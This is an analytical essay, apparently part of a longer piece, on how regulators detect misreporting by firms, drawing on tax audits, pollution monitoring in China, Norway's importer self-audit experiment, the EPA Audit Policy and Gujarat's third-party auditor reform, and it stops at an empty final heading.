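Random audits are expensive, and the IRS now does fewer of them. Vossler, Goldin and Ho, in *Using Anomaly Scores from Unlabeled Data to Improve Supervised Risk Estimation*, tried to make up for this with unaudited tax returns. They used about 1.3 million of them to learn how the lines of a business tax return usually relate to one another, then predicted each line from the others. A line's anomaly score is the reported amount minus the prediction. For example, if businesses with similar revenue and costs usually claim $4,000 for travel and one claims $10,000, its travel line has an anomaly score of 6,000.

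Because an unusual return may be honest, the researchers added the anomaly scores to the features of a model trained on random audits rather than relying on the scores alone. When 1.5% of returns could be audited, audits chosen with the combined model found on average 8% more misreported money per audit than those chosen with the same model without the scores. For the expenses that people misreport most, the gain was only about 3.5%. A standard anomaly detector that used no audit results did far worse than the combined model. The anomaly scores helped most when there were few audited returns to train on.

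Some regulators have no random inspections, only a list of firms they have caught. *Efficient Detection of Environmental Violators* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) worked with such a list in China. It used positive and unlabeled learning, which treats the caught firms as violators and all the others as unknown. An ordinary model would count the uncaught firms as honest.

The self-reports came from monitors on factory chimneys, which send readings automatically to a public database. The factories control the equipment and can tamper with it. *Using AI to Identify Fraudulent Environmental Reporting* reports that the researchers examined 18 months of readings from more than 7,000 factories. They looked for six warning signs, such as long runs of zeros, missing data and abnormally low pollution, and measured how much of the time each was present. A factory would therefore stand out if its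 readings were odd for months, but not if they were odd for only a few hours.

China's environment ministry then inspected the five most suspicious firms. At a large steel manufacturer, inspectors found a hidden break in the monitor's intake that let in extra oxygen and diluted the pollutants. Two firms had replaced their monitors just before the inspection, perhaps because someone had warned them. A fourth could not explain its readings, and the fifth had recently installed cleaner equipment.

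Li counts four of the five as suspicious or fraudulent, but inspectors confirmed falsification at only one. The 95% interval for that one-in-five hit rate runs from under 1% to over 70%, and the ministry inspected no randomly chosen firms for comparison. A model trained on caught firms will tend to find others that cheat in the same way, and may miss those that use cleverer methods.

### Two organisations check the same flags

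A trial in Wisconsin comes closer to a split audit because two organisations separately checked the cases that one model flagged, though neither was a regulated firm. The model searched satellite images for manure spread on snow-covered fields. Rain and melting snow can wash this manure into rivers, so Wisconsin generally prohibits large farms from spreading liquid manure in February and March, and solid manure on frozen or snowy ground.

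In early 2023 volunteers for the Environmental Law and Policy Center, an advocacy group, drove to the flagged fields. Staff at the state's Department of Natural Resources examined their own set of images and followed up the convincing ones with visits or calls to farmers. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, report these results:

| | Advocacy group | State agency |
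|---|---|---|
| Flags received | 536 | 533 |
| Flags followed up in the field | 383 | 123 |
| Manure confirmed | 93 | 64 |
| Clear violations | not assessed | 11 |

The group confirmed manure at 24% of the flags it followed up and the agency at 52%. These rates aren't directly comparable because the agency's inspectors had already discarded images that seemed to show trees or buildings, while the volunteers tried to visit every flagged site and often could not see the field from the road. If we count the discarded images as false alarms and compare flags with similar scores, the gap largely disappears. Both organisations confirmed about 35% of the flags that scored above 0.8 and under 10% of those between 0.5 and 0.6.

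Only five flags received a follow-up from both organisations, which agreed on four of them. Five is far too few for the capture-recapture method. The trial also can't show how much manure farmers spread overall, because it concentrated on the highest scores and did not sample the rest.

The agency confirmed manure on some fields, but most of it was legal. Some came from farms with fewer than 1,000 animal units, which are exempt, and some had reportedly been on the fields since January, before the ban began. The researchers could check this last claim against older satellite images, which supported it in at least 18 of 27 cases. A regulator can use archived data to test a firm's explanation without another visit.

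The agency found 11 violations, compared with one or two in a normal year, but its staff doubted that the tool was worth the effort. The model had learned to detect manure, which is not always a violation. The advocacy group was more enthusiastic because it also wanted to document legal pollution.

### Automated checks of electronic reports

A regulator can also have a computer check every report as it arrives. At the end of 2007, Ohio introduced an online system for wastewater reports. If a plant entered a discharge above its permitted limit, the system emailed the plant within 24 hours. The plant could then correct a typing error or follow instructions for dealing with a real violation.

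Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton (2026), in *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance*, compared 1,584 plants in Ohio with 826 in Indiana, which had no mandatory system of this kind, from 2005 to 2012. They measured how much more each outcome changed in Ohio than in Indiana:

- **Complete reports.** The share of required reports that plants filed in full rose by about 7 percentage points, from 66% in 2005.
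- **Discharges.** Suspended solids, which are particles in the water, fell by about 0.23 relative to the permitted limit. Ohio's plants had averaged 0.59 of the limit in 2005. A measure of organic pollution also fell, but that result was weaker and not always statistically significant.
- **Reported violations.** The share of reports that showed a violation rose by about 1 point.

The increase in violations is relative to Indiana. Ohio's own rate fell from 2.7% in 2005 to 2.2% in 2012, but Indiana's fell much faster, from 6.6% to 3.3%. The result was also less certain when the researchers counted only whether a plant had any violation in a given month.

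A rise in reported violations can be good news, because the reported rate also depends on the share of violations that firms detect and report. Suppose 10% of plants break a rule and 30% of these violations appear in the reports, so the reported rate is 3%. If the true rate falls to 8% and the share reported rises to 50%, the reported rate rises to 4%. A regulator that punished firms for this increase would encourage them to report less.

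Ohio's lower discharges fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the plants measured the discharges themselves. Gray and colleagues consider deliberate falsification unlikely, since employees who misreport can go to prison. They also say they cannot separate real improvements from better record-keeping. Independent inspections could help by showing whether the firms' detection rate had risen.

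Ohio carried out about as many inspections as before but shifted them towards plants with many recent violations. This is sensible, but a plant that honestly reports violations can then expect more visits. The automatic check does not catch a plant that enters a false figure below the limit, and its warning gives a dishonest plant the chance to replace an accurate figure with a false one. A regulator could keep the original entries and treat frequent corrections as a reason to inspect.

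### Comparing a firm's report with its peers'

In competitive audit selection, a firm's chance of an audit depends on how its report compares with those of similar firms. For example, four plants might each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant and pay a charge of 10 per reported tonne. The regulator can audit one plant, and it fines that plant 20 for each unreported tonne.

If the regulator picks one of the four plants at random, each has a 25% chance of an audit. Hiding a tonne saves 10 and costs an expected 5, so every plant reports zero. Suppose the regulator instead audits whichever plant reports the least and draws lots if there is a tie. If all four report 80 tonnes, each has a 25% chance of a fine of 400, which costs it 100 on average. A plant that raises its report to 81 pays 10 more in charges but avoids the audit. The others have the same incentive, so reports rise until each plant hides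 only about two tonnes, when reporting another tonne costs as much as it saves.

Earlier research found that competitive audits make reports more truthful. Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà (2023), in *Compliance and Truthfulness*, tested whether they also make firms pollute less. Their online experiment varied whether participants had information about one another's emissions. With that information, competitive audits brought emissions closer to the best level for society than random audits, though still somewhat short of full compliance. Real firms may not behave like participants in an online experiment, especially if they can talk to each other. In the invented example, four plants that agreed to report nothing would each pay 500 on average, compared with 990 when they compete.

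The method also depends on choosing comparable firms. If one of the four plants cut its emissions to 60 tonnes and honestly reported 60, the regulator would audit it every time. The other three could then report 61 and safely hide 39 tonnes each.

### How firms adapt to a known rule

Firms that know how a regulator chooses its cases can avoid being chosen. In Iowa, where hog farms of every size need a permit, unusually many report herds just below the size at which stricter rules apply, according to a study that Rothbacher and colleagues cite. Factories in China could similarly learn to avoid the six warning signs, for instance by inventing readings that vary as real ones do.

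Simple rules are the easiest to work out and can still be effective. Gray and colleagues cite a study which found that choosing which workplaces to inspect based on their accident history, or on a model's predictions, could have prevented up to twice as many serious injuries as choosing at random. But an employer that knows inspections are based on accident history has a reason to report fewer accidents.

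Firms find it harder to adapt to a secret model. Norwegian taxpayers could not predict the cut-off for an audit, because it depended on the authority's capacity and each score combined almost fifty characteristics. The regulator can also rely less on features that firms report about themselves. Even if the model is secret, however, a firm that goes several years without an inspection may conclude that its score is low and relax its standards. Hino and her colleagues recommended choosing some facilities at random whatever their score, so that no firm could count on avoiding inspection, and retraining the model from time to time.

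The random inspections also help a regulator interpret changes in the violation rate among flagged sites. Suppose that rate falls from 40% to 20% over three years. If firms have become more compliant, the rate in the random sample should fall too. If it stays the same, firms have probably learned how to avoid the flags, and the regulator needs to retrain its model on the violations found in the random inspections.

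## Norway: firms' own audits against government inspections

In 2007, Norway's environmental protection agency began to enforce rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys, electronics and building products. It had hardly checked the importers before, so it had no inspection records to train a risk model on. It therefore chose firms at random, then randomly assigned each one to audit itself or be inspected by an official.

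Telle (2012) analysed the results in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*. He worked at Statistics Norway, the national statistics office, and had helped the agency set up the experiment. He calls it the first field experiment on how environmental agencies monitor firms and enforce their rules.

The experiment was a split audit in the divided form, but it had no flagged pool. It compared self-audits with visits across a population of importers instead of within one firm, so the results measure how reliable the importers' self-audits were on average.

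### How the agency assigned the audits

The agency used customs records to list about 2,000 firms that imported manufactured goods from Asia. It grouped them by type of product and by three priority levels, which were based on size and possible harm, and sampled the top level more heavily. Within each group, staff put the firms in random order in a spreadsheet and worked down the list until they had enough.

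In an earlier report on the same audits, *Effekter av Klifs tilsyn* (2011), Telle gives the numbers for the three rounds up to 2010:

| | Self-audits | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 596 | 147 |
| Completed | 420 | 114 |
| Found at least one violation | 30% | 54% |

Both kinds of audit used the same form, which was about eight pages long. It covered the firm's knowledge of the rules and its compliance with them, the hazardous substances in its products, and its handling of waste. In a self-audit, the firm filled in the form and posted it to the agency, while during an inspection an official filled it in at the firm. An official at the agency's office then read every form and recorded whether the firm had broken any rule.

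The law required firms to take part, but they did not know they were in an experiment. They had no more reason to be careful than in any other audit, so the results probably reflect how such firms normally fill in a self-audit.

### How much the self-audits missed

Self-audits identified violators at a rate of 30%, compared with 54% for visits. The difference is 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 5 points and a 95% interval of about 14 to 34. The self-audit rate was 56% of the visit rate, with an interval of roughly 44% to 70%. Telle mistakenly writes that self-audits caught 80% fewer violators. They caught 44% fewer, which means that visits caught 80% more.

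These figures count firms, not violations, so an importer with one violation counts the same as an importer with ten. The self-audits may have missed a larger share of violations than of firms with violations. According to Telle's Norwegian report, the agency marked a few violations as serious, and all of them were found during visits, although there were almost four completed self-audits for every visit. These serious violations were too few to analyse further.

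The visits found more than the firms' own audits did for all three product types. The gap was 26 points for consumer products and 11 for building products, but only 13 of the visits were to importers of building products.

### Did the importers hide violations?

Telle calls the gap evidence of "evasive reporting", which suggests that importers knew about violations and did not report them. The experiment can rule out some other explanations but not all.

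Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of almost five standard errors, even with only 114 visits. Differences between the two groups of firms are also unlikely to explain it, although the random assignment had some flaws. In 2008, a few groups of consumer-goods importers received only self-audits or only visits. The visited firms were also larger. They imported 51 million kroner of goods on average, compared with 27 million for the self-audited firms. When Telle compared firms within the same group and year, the difference in size was no longer statistically significant, and the gap in violations rose to 28 points.

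The missing audits are a bigger worry, because 28% of those assigned never produced a result. Most of the missing firms had closed or no longer imported the relevant goods, but some never returned the form. If all 176 firms with a missing self-audit had reported a violation, the violation rate for self-audits would have been 51%. That is still slightly below the 54% for visits, assuming the 33 missing visits would have found violations at the same rate as the completed ones. Probably far fewer of the 176 firms would have reported a violation. Of the 31 firms that dropped out one year and completed an audit the next, 45% had violations, about the same as firms audited for the first time.

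The officials may also have judged the visits more strictly. The agency tried to prevent this by using identical forms, but only a handful of people worked on the programme, and the person scoring a form might have visited the firm. Telle recommended in 2011 that the scorer not know which kind of audit a form came from. A year later he thought the problem was unlikely to be serious, since the officials scored a couple of hundred long forms each year. Even hiding the type of audit from the scorer would not have made the forms fully comparable. Telle notes that it was not always easy to tell from a form whether the firm had broken a rule, and an official who knows the rules will probably describe a problem more clearly than an importer would.

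The firms' own audits and the inspections used the same questions, but the inspections could cover more because an inspector at the firm could look at products and ask follow-up questions. The scores differed most on internal control, the procedures a firm uses to make sure it follows the rules. A firm might honestly describe its procedures as adequate when an inspector would see that nobody used them.

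Even if the visits and self-audits had checked the same things, the importers could have failed to report violations because they lacked skill, made little effort or lied. Many had never dealt with these rules before and may not have known what their products contained. Nobody checked whether the person who filled in the form had examined any products. Telle acknowledges in a footnote that the unreported violations could be due to ignorance, some of it self-imposed.

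The importers had reasons both to report honestly and to lie, so their incentives do not settle the question either. A firm that admitted a first violation usually received a warning and a deadline, while the agency reserved prosecution for cases such as falsified records. Lying therefore risked a heavier penalty than admitting a violation. But a firm that admitted a violation also had to correct it, which could mean giving up a profitable product.

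The abstract of the study's journal version, *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (2013), replaces "evasive reporting" with "under-reporting". The new term is a better description because the experiment shows that self-audits left out violations but doesn't show why.

The agency could have learned more from the duplicate form by visiting a random sample of firms soon after their self-audits arrived. Falsely claiming to keep a document is harder to excuse than misjudging whether a plastic is legal.

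### Announcing more audits

The agency also tested whether the prospect of more audits would improve compliance. Before some rounds, it told a randomly chosen group of importers by letter that it would audit more firms, and warned them that it could report serious violations to the police.

The letter had no visible benefit. Auditors found violations at 41% of the firms that had received it and 33% of those that had not. After adjustment for group and year, the rate was 2 percentage points higher among firms that had received the letter, with a standard error of 6. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 10 points to an increase of about 14, so the letter could have had a modest benefit that 327 audits were too few to detect.

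Telle thinks the agency's habit of issuing warnings may explain the result. In terms of the earlier comparison of *r* with *p* × *F*, the letter announced a higher *p*. But if a first detection leads only to a warning, *F* is close to zero, so a higher *p* hardly matters and firms can wait until the agency catches them.

The letter may also have been less frightening than the agency intended. Worried importers called the agency, and Telle suspects staff reassured them that enforcement would not be much stricter. The agency still audited only about one importer in ten each year.

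### Compliance after an audit

An actual audit had a much larger effect. Of the firms the agency had audited the year before, 26% had violations, compared with 41% of those it had not audited, a difference of 15 points with a standard error of 4. The rate was about 29% for firms that had completed a self-audit and 13% for those that had received a visit. That difference is statistically significant, although only 46 firms had a result in the year after a visit, and six of them had violations.

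Firms that waited for a warning before complying would produce this pattern. It is good news about the firms that the agency audited, but it provides little evidence about the other 90%.

Part of the apparent improvement could also come from firms learning to give better answers rather than complying better. About four in five audits were self-audits, so self-audits probably supplied most of the evidence on later compliance too, and a firm that has filled in the form once knows which answers lead to a warning letter. Telle adjusted for the type of follow-up audit and still found a reduction of 13 points, but this does not rule out such learning. A comparison based only on follow-up visits would be more convincing, though it would involve far fewer firms.

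### How many visits the agency needs

A visit detects more violators than a self-audit and improves later compliance more, but it costs much more. Telle's Norwegian report compares one visit with two self-audits, which together still cost far less. Two self-audits could be expected to find 0.60 violators, compared with 0.54 for one visit. They would also lower the chance of a violation the next year by 13 percentage points at each of two firms, while a visit would lower it by 29 points at one firm. The report therefore suggested that the agency consider doing more self-audits and fewer visits.

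Telle's 2012 paper, by contrast, warns that a shift towards self-reporting could be "devastating" for compliance. The two positions are compatible if the self-audits work only because visits continue. Importers may answer more truthfully when they think an official might come to check, and the experiment did not test what they would do without that possibility. The Norwegian report proposed a larger round of random visits every few years, perhaps every fifth, to check that the self-audits had not become less reliable.

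In the random draw, 29% of firms at the agency's top priority level had violations, compared with 47% and 43% at the two lower levels, after weighting for how often the agency drew from each group. Because the agency sampled the top level more heavily, it caught fewer violators than it would have with a completely random draw. The priorities may still have been reasonable, since they also reflected how much harm a violation could do, and most of the few serious violations were at the top level.

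### American firms that disclose their own violations

The Norwegian importers had to answer every question on the form, whereas firms using the US EPA's Audit Policy choose which violations to disclose in return for lower fines. The 2000 version of the policy required firms to disclose a violation within 21 days of finding it and correct it within 60. It waived the whole punitive part of the fine if the firm had found the violation through systematic auditing, and three quarters of it otherwise.

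Most of the disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping. Pfaff and colleagues compared fines before any reduction as a rough measure of severity. The average was $5,674 per disclosed violation, $17,800 in the EPA's own administrative cases and $527,236 in its court cases. Under each law, disclosed violations also had lower average fines than administrative cases, except under the Clean Air Act, which had hardly any disclosures.

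The way the policy reduces fines may explain part of this. Suppose that a share *x* of the fine *F* is punitive and the rest recovers what the firm gained from the violation. A firm that discloses pays only the second part, *F* × (1 − *x*), while a firm that hides the violation expects to pay *p* × *F*. Disclosure is cheaper when

1 − *x* < *p*.

If *p* is 5%, a firm gains from disclosure only if more than 95% of the fine is punitive. The telephone company that had failed to report its batteries met this condition, because it would have owed $2.38 million in punitive fines but had gained only $52,264. A factory that has put off buying a filter has usually saved much more, so it would still owe a large sum after disclosing. *F* cancels out of the condition, so raising all fines in proportion would not lead firms to disclose more emissions violations.

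Pfaff and colleagues could not test this explanation properly because the EPA's files rarely split the fines into their two parts. They also suggest that some firms may have disclosed minor violations to distract the EPA from major ones, or not disclosed emissions because they feared private lawsuits.

### What happened to the firms that disclosed

Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, examined what happened at sites covered by the Clean Air Act after they disclosed violations. They matched 688 of these facilities with others in the same industry that had not disclosed violations but had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years, and compared how the two groups' records changed.

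In the five years after disclosure, the disclosing facilities had about 20% fewer inspections than the matched ones, with a 95% interval of 13% to 27%. The reduction was 27% for facilities with no recent violations. Facilities with recent violations had no clear reduction, although that sample was much smaller.

Inspectors also found fewer violations on the visits they did make. The paper describes inspections as more than twice as likely to be clean after disclosure, but its figure of 2.16 is an odds ratio. About 85% of inspections in the sample were clean, and from that baseline the ratio implies a rise to about 92%, with an interval of 87% to 96%.

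These results are consistent with the minor disclosures, because one study covered what firms chose to disclose and the other covered what inspectors later found at their sites. A firm that starts auditing itself might find a leaking valve and a missing form. It could repair the valve without telling anyone, disclose the missing form, and then pass an inspection that checks both. Pfaff and colleagues think firms probably never report many of their self-audits to the EPA, and they point out that quiet repairs could still count as a success for the regulator.

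Disclosure may also be a sign of a careful firm rather than a cause of better compliance. A new manager who takes the rules seriously might both disclose old violations and prevent new ones, and matching facilities on their past records would not remove this difference. A later version of the study, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that accidents and other abnormal events that caused toxic pollution became less common at facilities that had committed to police themselves, but only at those with clean records.

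Inspectors may have recorded fewer violations because they became more lenient, which would be less reassuring than real improvement. Toffel and Short cite research showing that inspectors record fewer violations at firms they regard as cooperative, and say their inspection data can't separate leniency from real improvement. The published article, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), reports better environmental performance as well as better compliance, so leniency is less likely to explain the whole effect, though it could still explain some of the drop in recorded violations.

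Later work by Short suggests that regulators should keep visiting firms that promise to police themselves. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports her findings that such promises improve compliance only under certain conditions and that watching firms is more effective than warning them. In the Norwegian experiment, too, audits improved compliance and the warning letter did not. If regulators respond to disclosures with fewer inspections, a firm may be able to lower its own *p* by disclosing a few missing forms. The EPA could guard against this, and also test for leniency, by sending inspectors to a random sample of facilities without telling them which had disclosed violations.

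## Gujarat: auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audit

Many regulators have firms hire a private auditor, who inspects the firm and reports to the regulator. The Indian state of Gujarat has required such third-party audits since 1996, when its High Court introduced them because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing pollution limits.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether these auditors told the truth and whether they would report differently if someone other than the plant chose and paid them. The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

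The Gujarat case resembles the duplicate form of a split audit because a second team remeasured pollution that an auditor had already measured. However, the auditors were outsiders hired by the plants rather than the plants' own staff, and there was no flagged pool.

### The old system

An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify an auditor who filed a false report. A plant that filed no audit risked closure.

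But the plant chose the auditor and negotiated the fee. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At these prices, auditors probably often skipped some measurements. According to the 2012 draft of *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, many of the most reputable auditors had scaled back or closed their audit businesses to focus on consulting.

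The board thought the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never used them, and lost in 2010. A teaching case by Pande (2016), one of the researchers, quotes the court's order that the board put the data to "meaningful use".

### The four changes

The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform changed four things.

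The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor that it had to use. Plants could no longer dismiss a strict auditor, so auditors had less to gain from a reputation for leniency.

**Payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool that the researchers had raised. The fee covered the average cost of a proper audit plus a small profit, and it did not depend on what the auditor reported.

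Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew the 20% figure, but the visits were unannounced. The colleges were licensed to audit a different class of plants, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked, unlike the American audit firms that used to review one another.

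In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000.

The researchers scored each auditor by subtracting the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading, then dividing by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, which measures how widely they varied. If an auditor reported 100, the back-check found 150 and the standard deviation was 100, the score was −0.5. They averaged the scores for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results.

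Errors in opposite directions cancel out in such an average, so an auditor whose readings were sometimes too high and sometimes too low could still earn the bonus. This is sensible, because a plant's emissions change between visits and even a perfect auditor would not match every back-check. The formula mainly penalises auditors who repeatedly err in the same direction.

### What the back-checks found

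Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. These results did not affect anyone's pay. Comparing the two groups gives the following shares of readings above the legal limit:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Auditors' rate divided by back-check rate | 35% | 86% |

Under the old system, auditors reported about one violation for every three that the back-checkers found. Their reports overstated compliance by 28.8 percentage points (95% interval about 24 to 33). The reform reduced this gap by 23.4 points (interval about 16 to 31), leaving about 5. Duflo and colleagues describe this as a fall of about 80% in false reports of compliance. The remaining gap was in the water readings, where auditors still overstated compliance by about 11 points. For air pollutants,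 they reported slightly more violations than the back-checkers did.

These percentages are shares of readings, about seven per plant, so they do not show how many plants had at least one false reading. The researchers also did not choose plants evenly for back-checks under the old system. They gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the reform, and auditors who worked only under the old system may have been better or worse.

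In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the same firm's reports could be compared under each. Over the two years, a firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at reformed plants than at the others, with a confidence interval of about 14 to 22. The reform therefore changed how the same firms reported, in addition to any effect it had on which firms took the work.

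This comparison also makes lack of skill an unlikely explanation. The Norwegian importers may not have known what their products contained, but the Gujarat auditors reported far more violations when the terms of their work changed. At plants that paid too little for a proper audit, the auditors may have invented readings rather than measured violations and hidden them, though that would also be dishonest.

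Some of the auditors' accuracy may have come from learning about back-checks before they filed their reports. Their annual reports were due in February of the following year, so an auditor who heard about a back-check from the plant may have had time to correct a reading. A regulator could prevent this by requiring auditors to file each reading before the back-check.

### Why readings bunched below the limit

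The false reports tended to put pollution just below the legal limit, a pattern called bunching. For suspended particles, such as soot and dust, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of this limit, or roughly 113 to 150 milligrams.

Bunching can have innocent causes. Filters cost money to run, so a plant might clean its gases just enough to comply. Or the regulator may have set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, the plants' true emissions would be just below the limit, and the back-checkers would have found the same cluster.

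Only 19% of the back-checkers' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 73% of the auditors' readings. The back-checkers found 59% of readings above the limit, while the auditors reported 7%. If the back-checks show how much such plants really emit, at least 54 of every 73 reports that auditors placed in the narrow range were wrong. Almost all of the 54 extra reports came from plants over the limit, because the two sets of readings differed by only about two percentage points in the range below 75%.

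These totals don't show which 54 reports were wrong. Any one of the 73 plants might really have emitted 140 milligrams on the day of the audit. Even a back-check of 170 at the same plant would not prove that the auditor lied, because emissions vary and the two visits were days apart. Over many plants, though, chance variation should raise about as many readings as it lowers, so it can't explain why the auditors' figures were so much lower overall. The board could therefore conclude that the auditors as a group were unreliable, but it would need other evidence, such as missing laboratory records, to strike off any particular auditor.

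Temporary cleanups on audit days probably explain little of the gap. Plants knew when the auditor would come but not when the back-checkers would, so they could have run their filters properly for the audit, and the auditor would then have truthfully recorded unusually clean gas. But plants under the reform had the same notice, and the gap there was much smaller. Cleaning up for a day would also be unlikely to put so many readings in such a narrow range.

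A dishonest auditor has a reason to report a figure just below the limit. Such a figure makes the plant look compliant and, as Duflo and colleagues suggest, probably attracts less attention than a very low one. They also found in the 2012 draft that false reports were most common for the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty.

A regulator can look for bunching in reports it already has and use it to decide which auditors to back-check. But auditors who know about the test can spread their invented readings more widely. The reform did not eliminate bunching, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings under it were in the narrow range, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

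### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, leaving out those also receiving extra inspections in a companion experiment. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.41. The estimated fall was 0.30 standard deviations for water pollutants and 0.05 for air pollutants, but neither estimate is clearly different from zero.

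The overall result depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was barely distinguishable from zero. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

The share of readings that met the legal limits was only 2.7 percentage points higher at the reformed plants, with an interval from about 3 points lower to 8 points higher. Pollution could fall without many more readings meeting the limits because many plants were so far above them. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but the average back-check reading at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment was 191. A plant at that level could halve its pollution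 and still be at about three times the limit.

The board's penalties may explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. The board threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it exceeded the limit tenfold. In the earlier comparison of *r* with *p* × *F*, honest audits raised *p* for every plant, but *F* was large only for extreme polluters, so a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money on cleaning up.

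Each year, about 30% of all the plants filed no audit, and the reform hardly changed that share. Among plants that did file, the fall in pollution was smaller than among all plants and not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues think that especially dirty plants avoided filing under the old system. A regulator that back-checks only the audits it receives would miss such plants, so it should also inspect some of those that file nothing.

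The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that these numbers rest on strong assumptions and include only part of what the plants spent on cleaning up. The gain in accuracy might also be smaller elsewhere, because the old system was so poor that its regulator ignored the results.

### Which change made the difference

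The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination would have divided the plants into 16 groups of about 30, and groups that size are far too small for a useful comparison.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. A flat fee does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor. Random assignment removes that choice, but without back-checks a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor. With back-checks alone, auditors would still depend on plants for their next job. This reasoning about incentives is plausible, but the experiment did not establish it.

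Pay for accuracy started a year after the other reforms, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new audit system had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations (interval about 0.08 to 0.44) at the start of the second year. Plants under the old system showed no such jump. The researchers conclude that the bonus made the reports more accurate.

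At the same time, though, the number of audit firms working under the reform rose from 18 to 27, and the researchers showed auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings. Learning that their readings had been scored might have made auditors more careful even without a bonus.

Back-checks may also have improved reporting on their own. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old system reported more accurately at other plants under that system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. Higher pay by itself probably didn't make auditors more honest. The extra income would have helped a firm do better work at all its plants, but firms that worked under both systems reported differently in each.

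Gujarat adopted parts of the package in January 2015. According to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, a summary from a research centre that helped pay for the study, the new guidelines assign auditors at random and end negotiation over fees. India introduced national audit rules in August 2025, and Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that they also assign auditors at random. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the national system still needs repeat audits by regulators and a central pool for fees, so that plants don't pay auditors directly. The experiment supports adding both, since it never tested random assignment alone.

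### More inspections, but little more compliance

The board could have sent its own inspectors more often instead of improving the private audits. The same researchers tested this in a companion experiment with 960 plants, including those in the audit experiment. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, they randomly chose 481 plants for extra inspections. Each was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the following three quarters. The inspectors could not choose which of these plants received the extra visits.

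Inspections roughly doubled, from two to four per plant each year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' preliminary report to their funder, found that the board cited more of these plants for violations and threatened more with closure. Pollution was about 0.1 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, a difference not distinguishable from zero. The final analysis, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), found only a slight increase in compliance.

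The estimated reductions in pollution are 0.21 for better audits and 0.1 for extra inspections, but both estimates are too uncertain to show that better audits reduce pollution more.

The extra inspections, which were assigned at random, found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose for itself. Duflo and colleagues think this is why the extra inspections had little effect. The board saved its harshest penalties for extreme violators, so most of the extra visits could lead only to a warning or a citation. A summary of the research grant on Grantome calls this a costly way to reduce pollution, because the board had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

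The board had been using its discretion to concentrate inspections on a few plants. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. To test whether this targeting was useful, the researchers built a model of a regulator that sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most, and estimated the model's main quantities from the experiment. In their simulations, inspections assigned by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

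That figure depends on the model, since the experiment only added random visits to the ones the board chose and never replaced them. Still, it suggests that officials have useful knowledge about plants, and that a rule against discretion would waste it. Officials can also use discretion to spare a plant that bribes them, but in Gujarat the benefits of discretion seem to have outweighed any such abuse.

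The board's information was nevertheless poor, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Better information could come from a statistical model of risk or from truthful audits, which would show the board each year which plants exceeded the limits and by how much. Audit reports under the old system were little help because they placed most plants just below the limit.

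Officials can also use their knowledge in a split audit by choosing sites they find suspicious, as long as a random draw then divides those sites between the firm and the agency.

### Financial auditors still work for their clients

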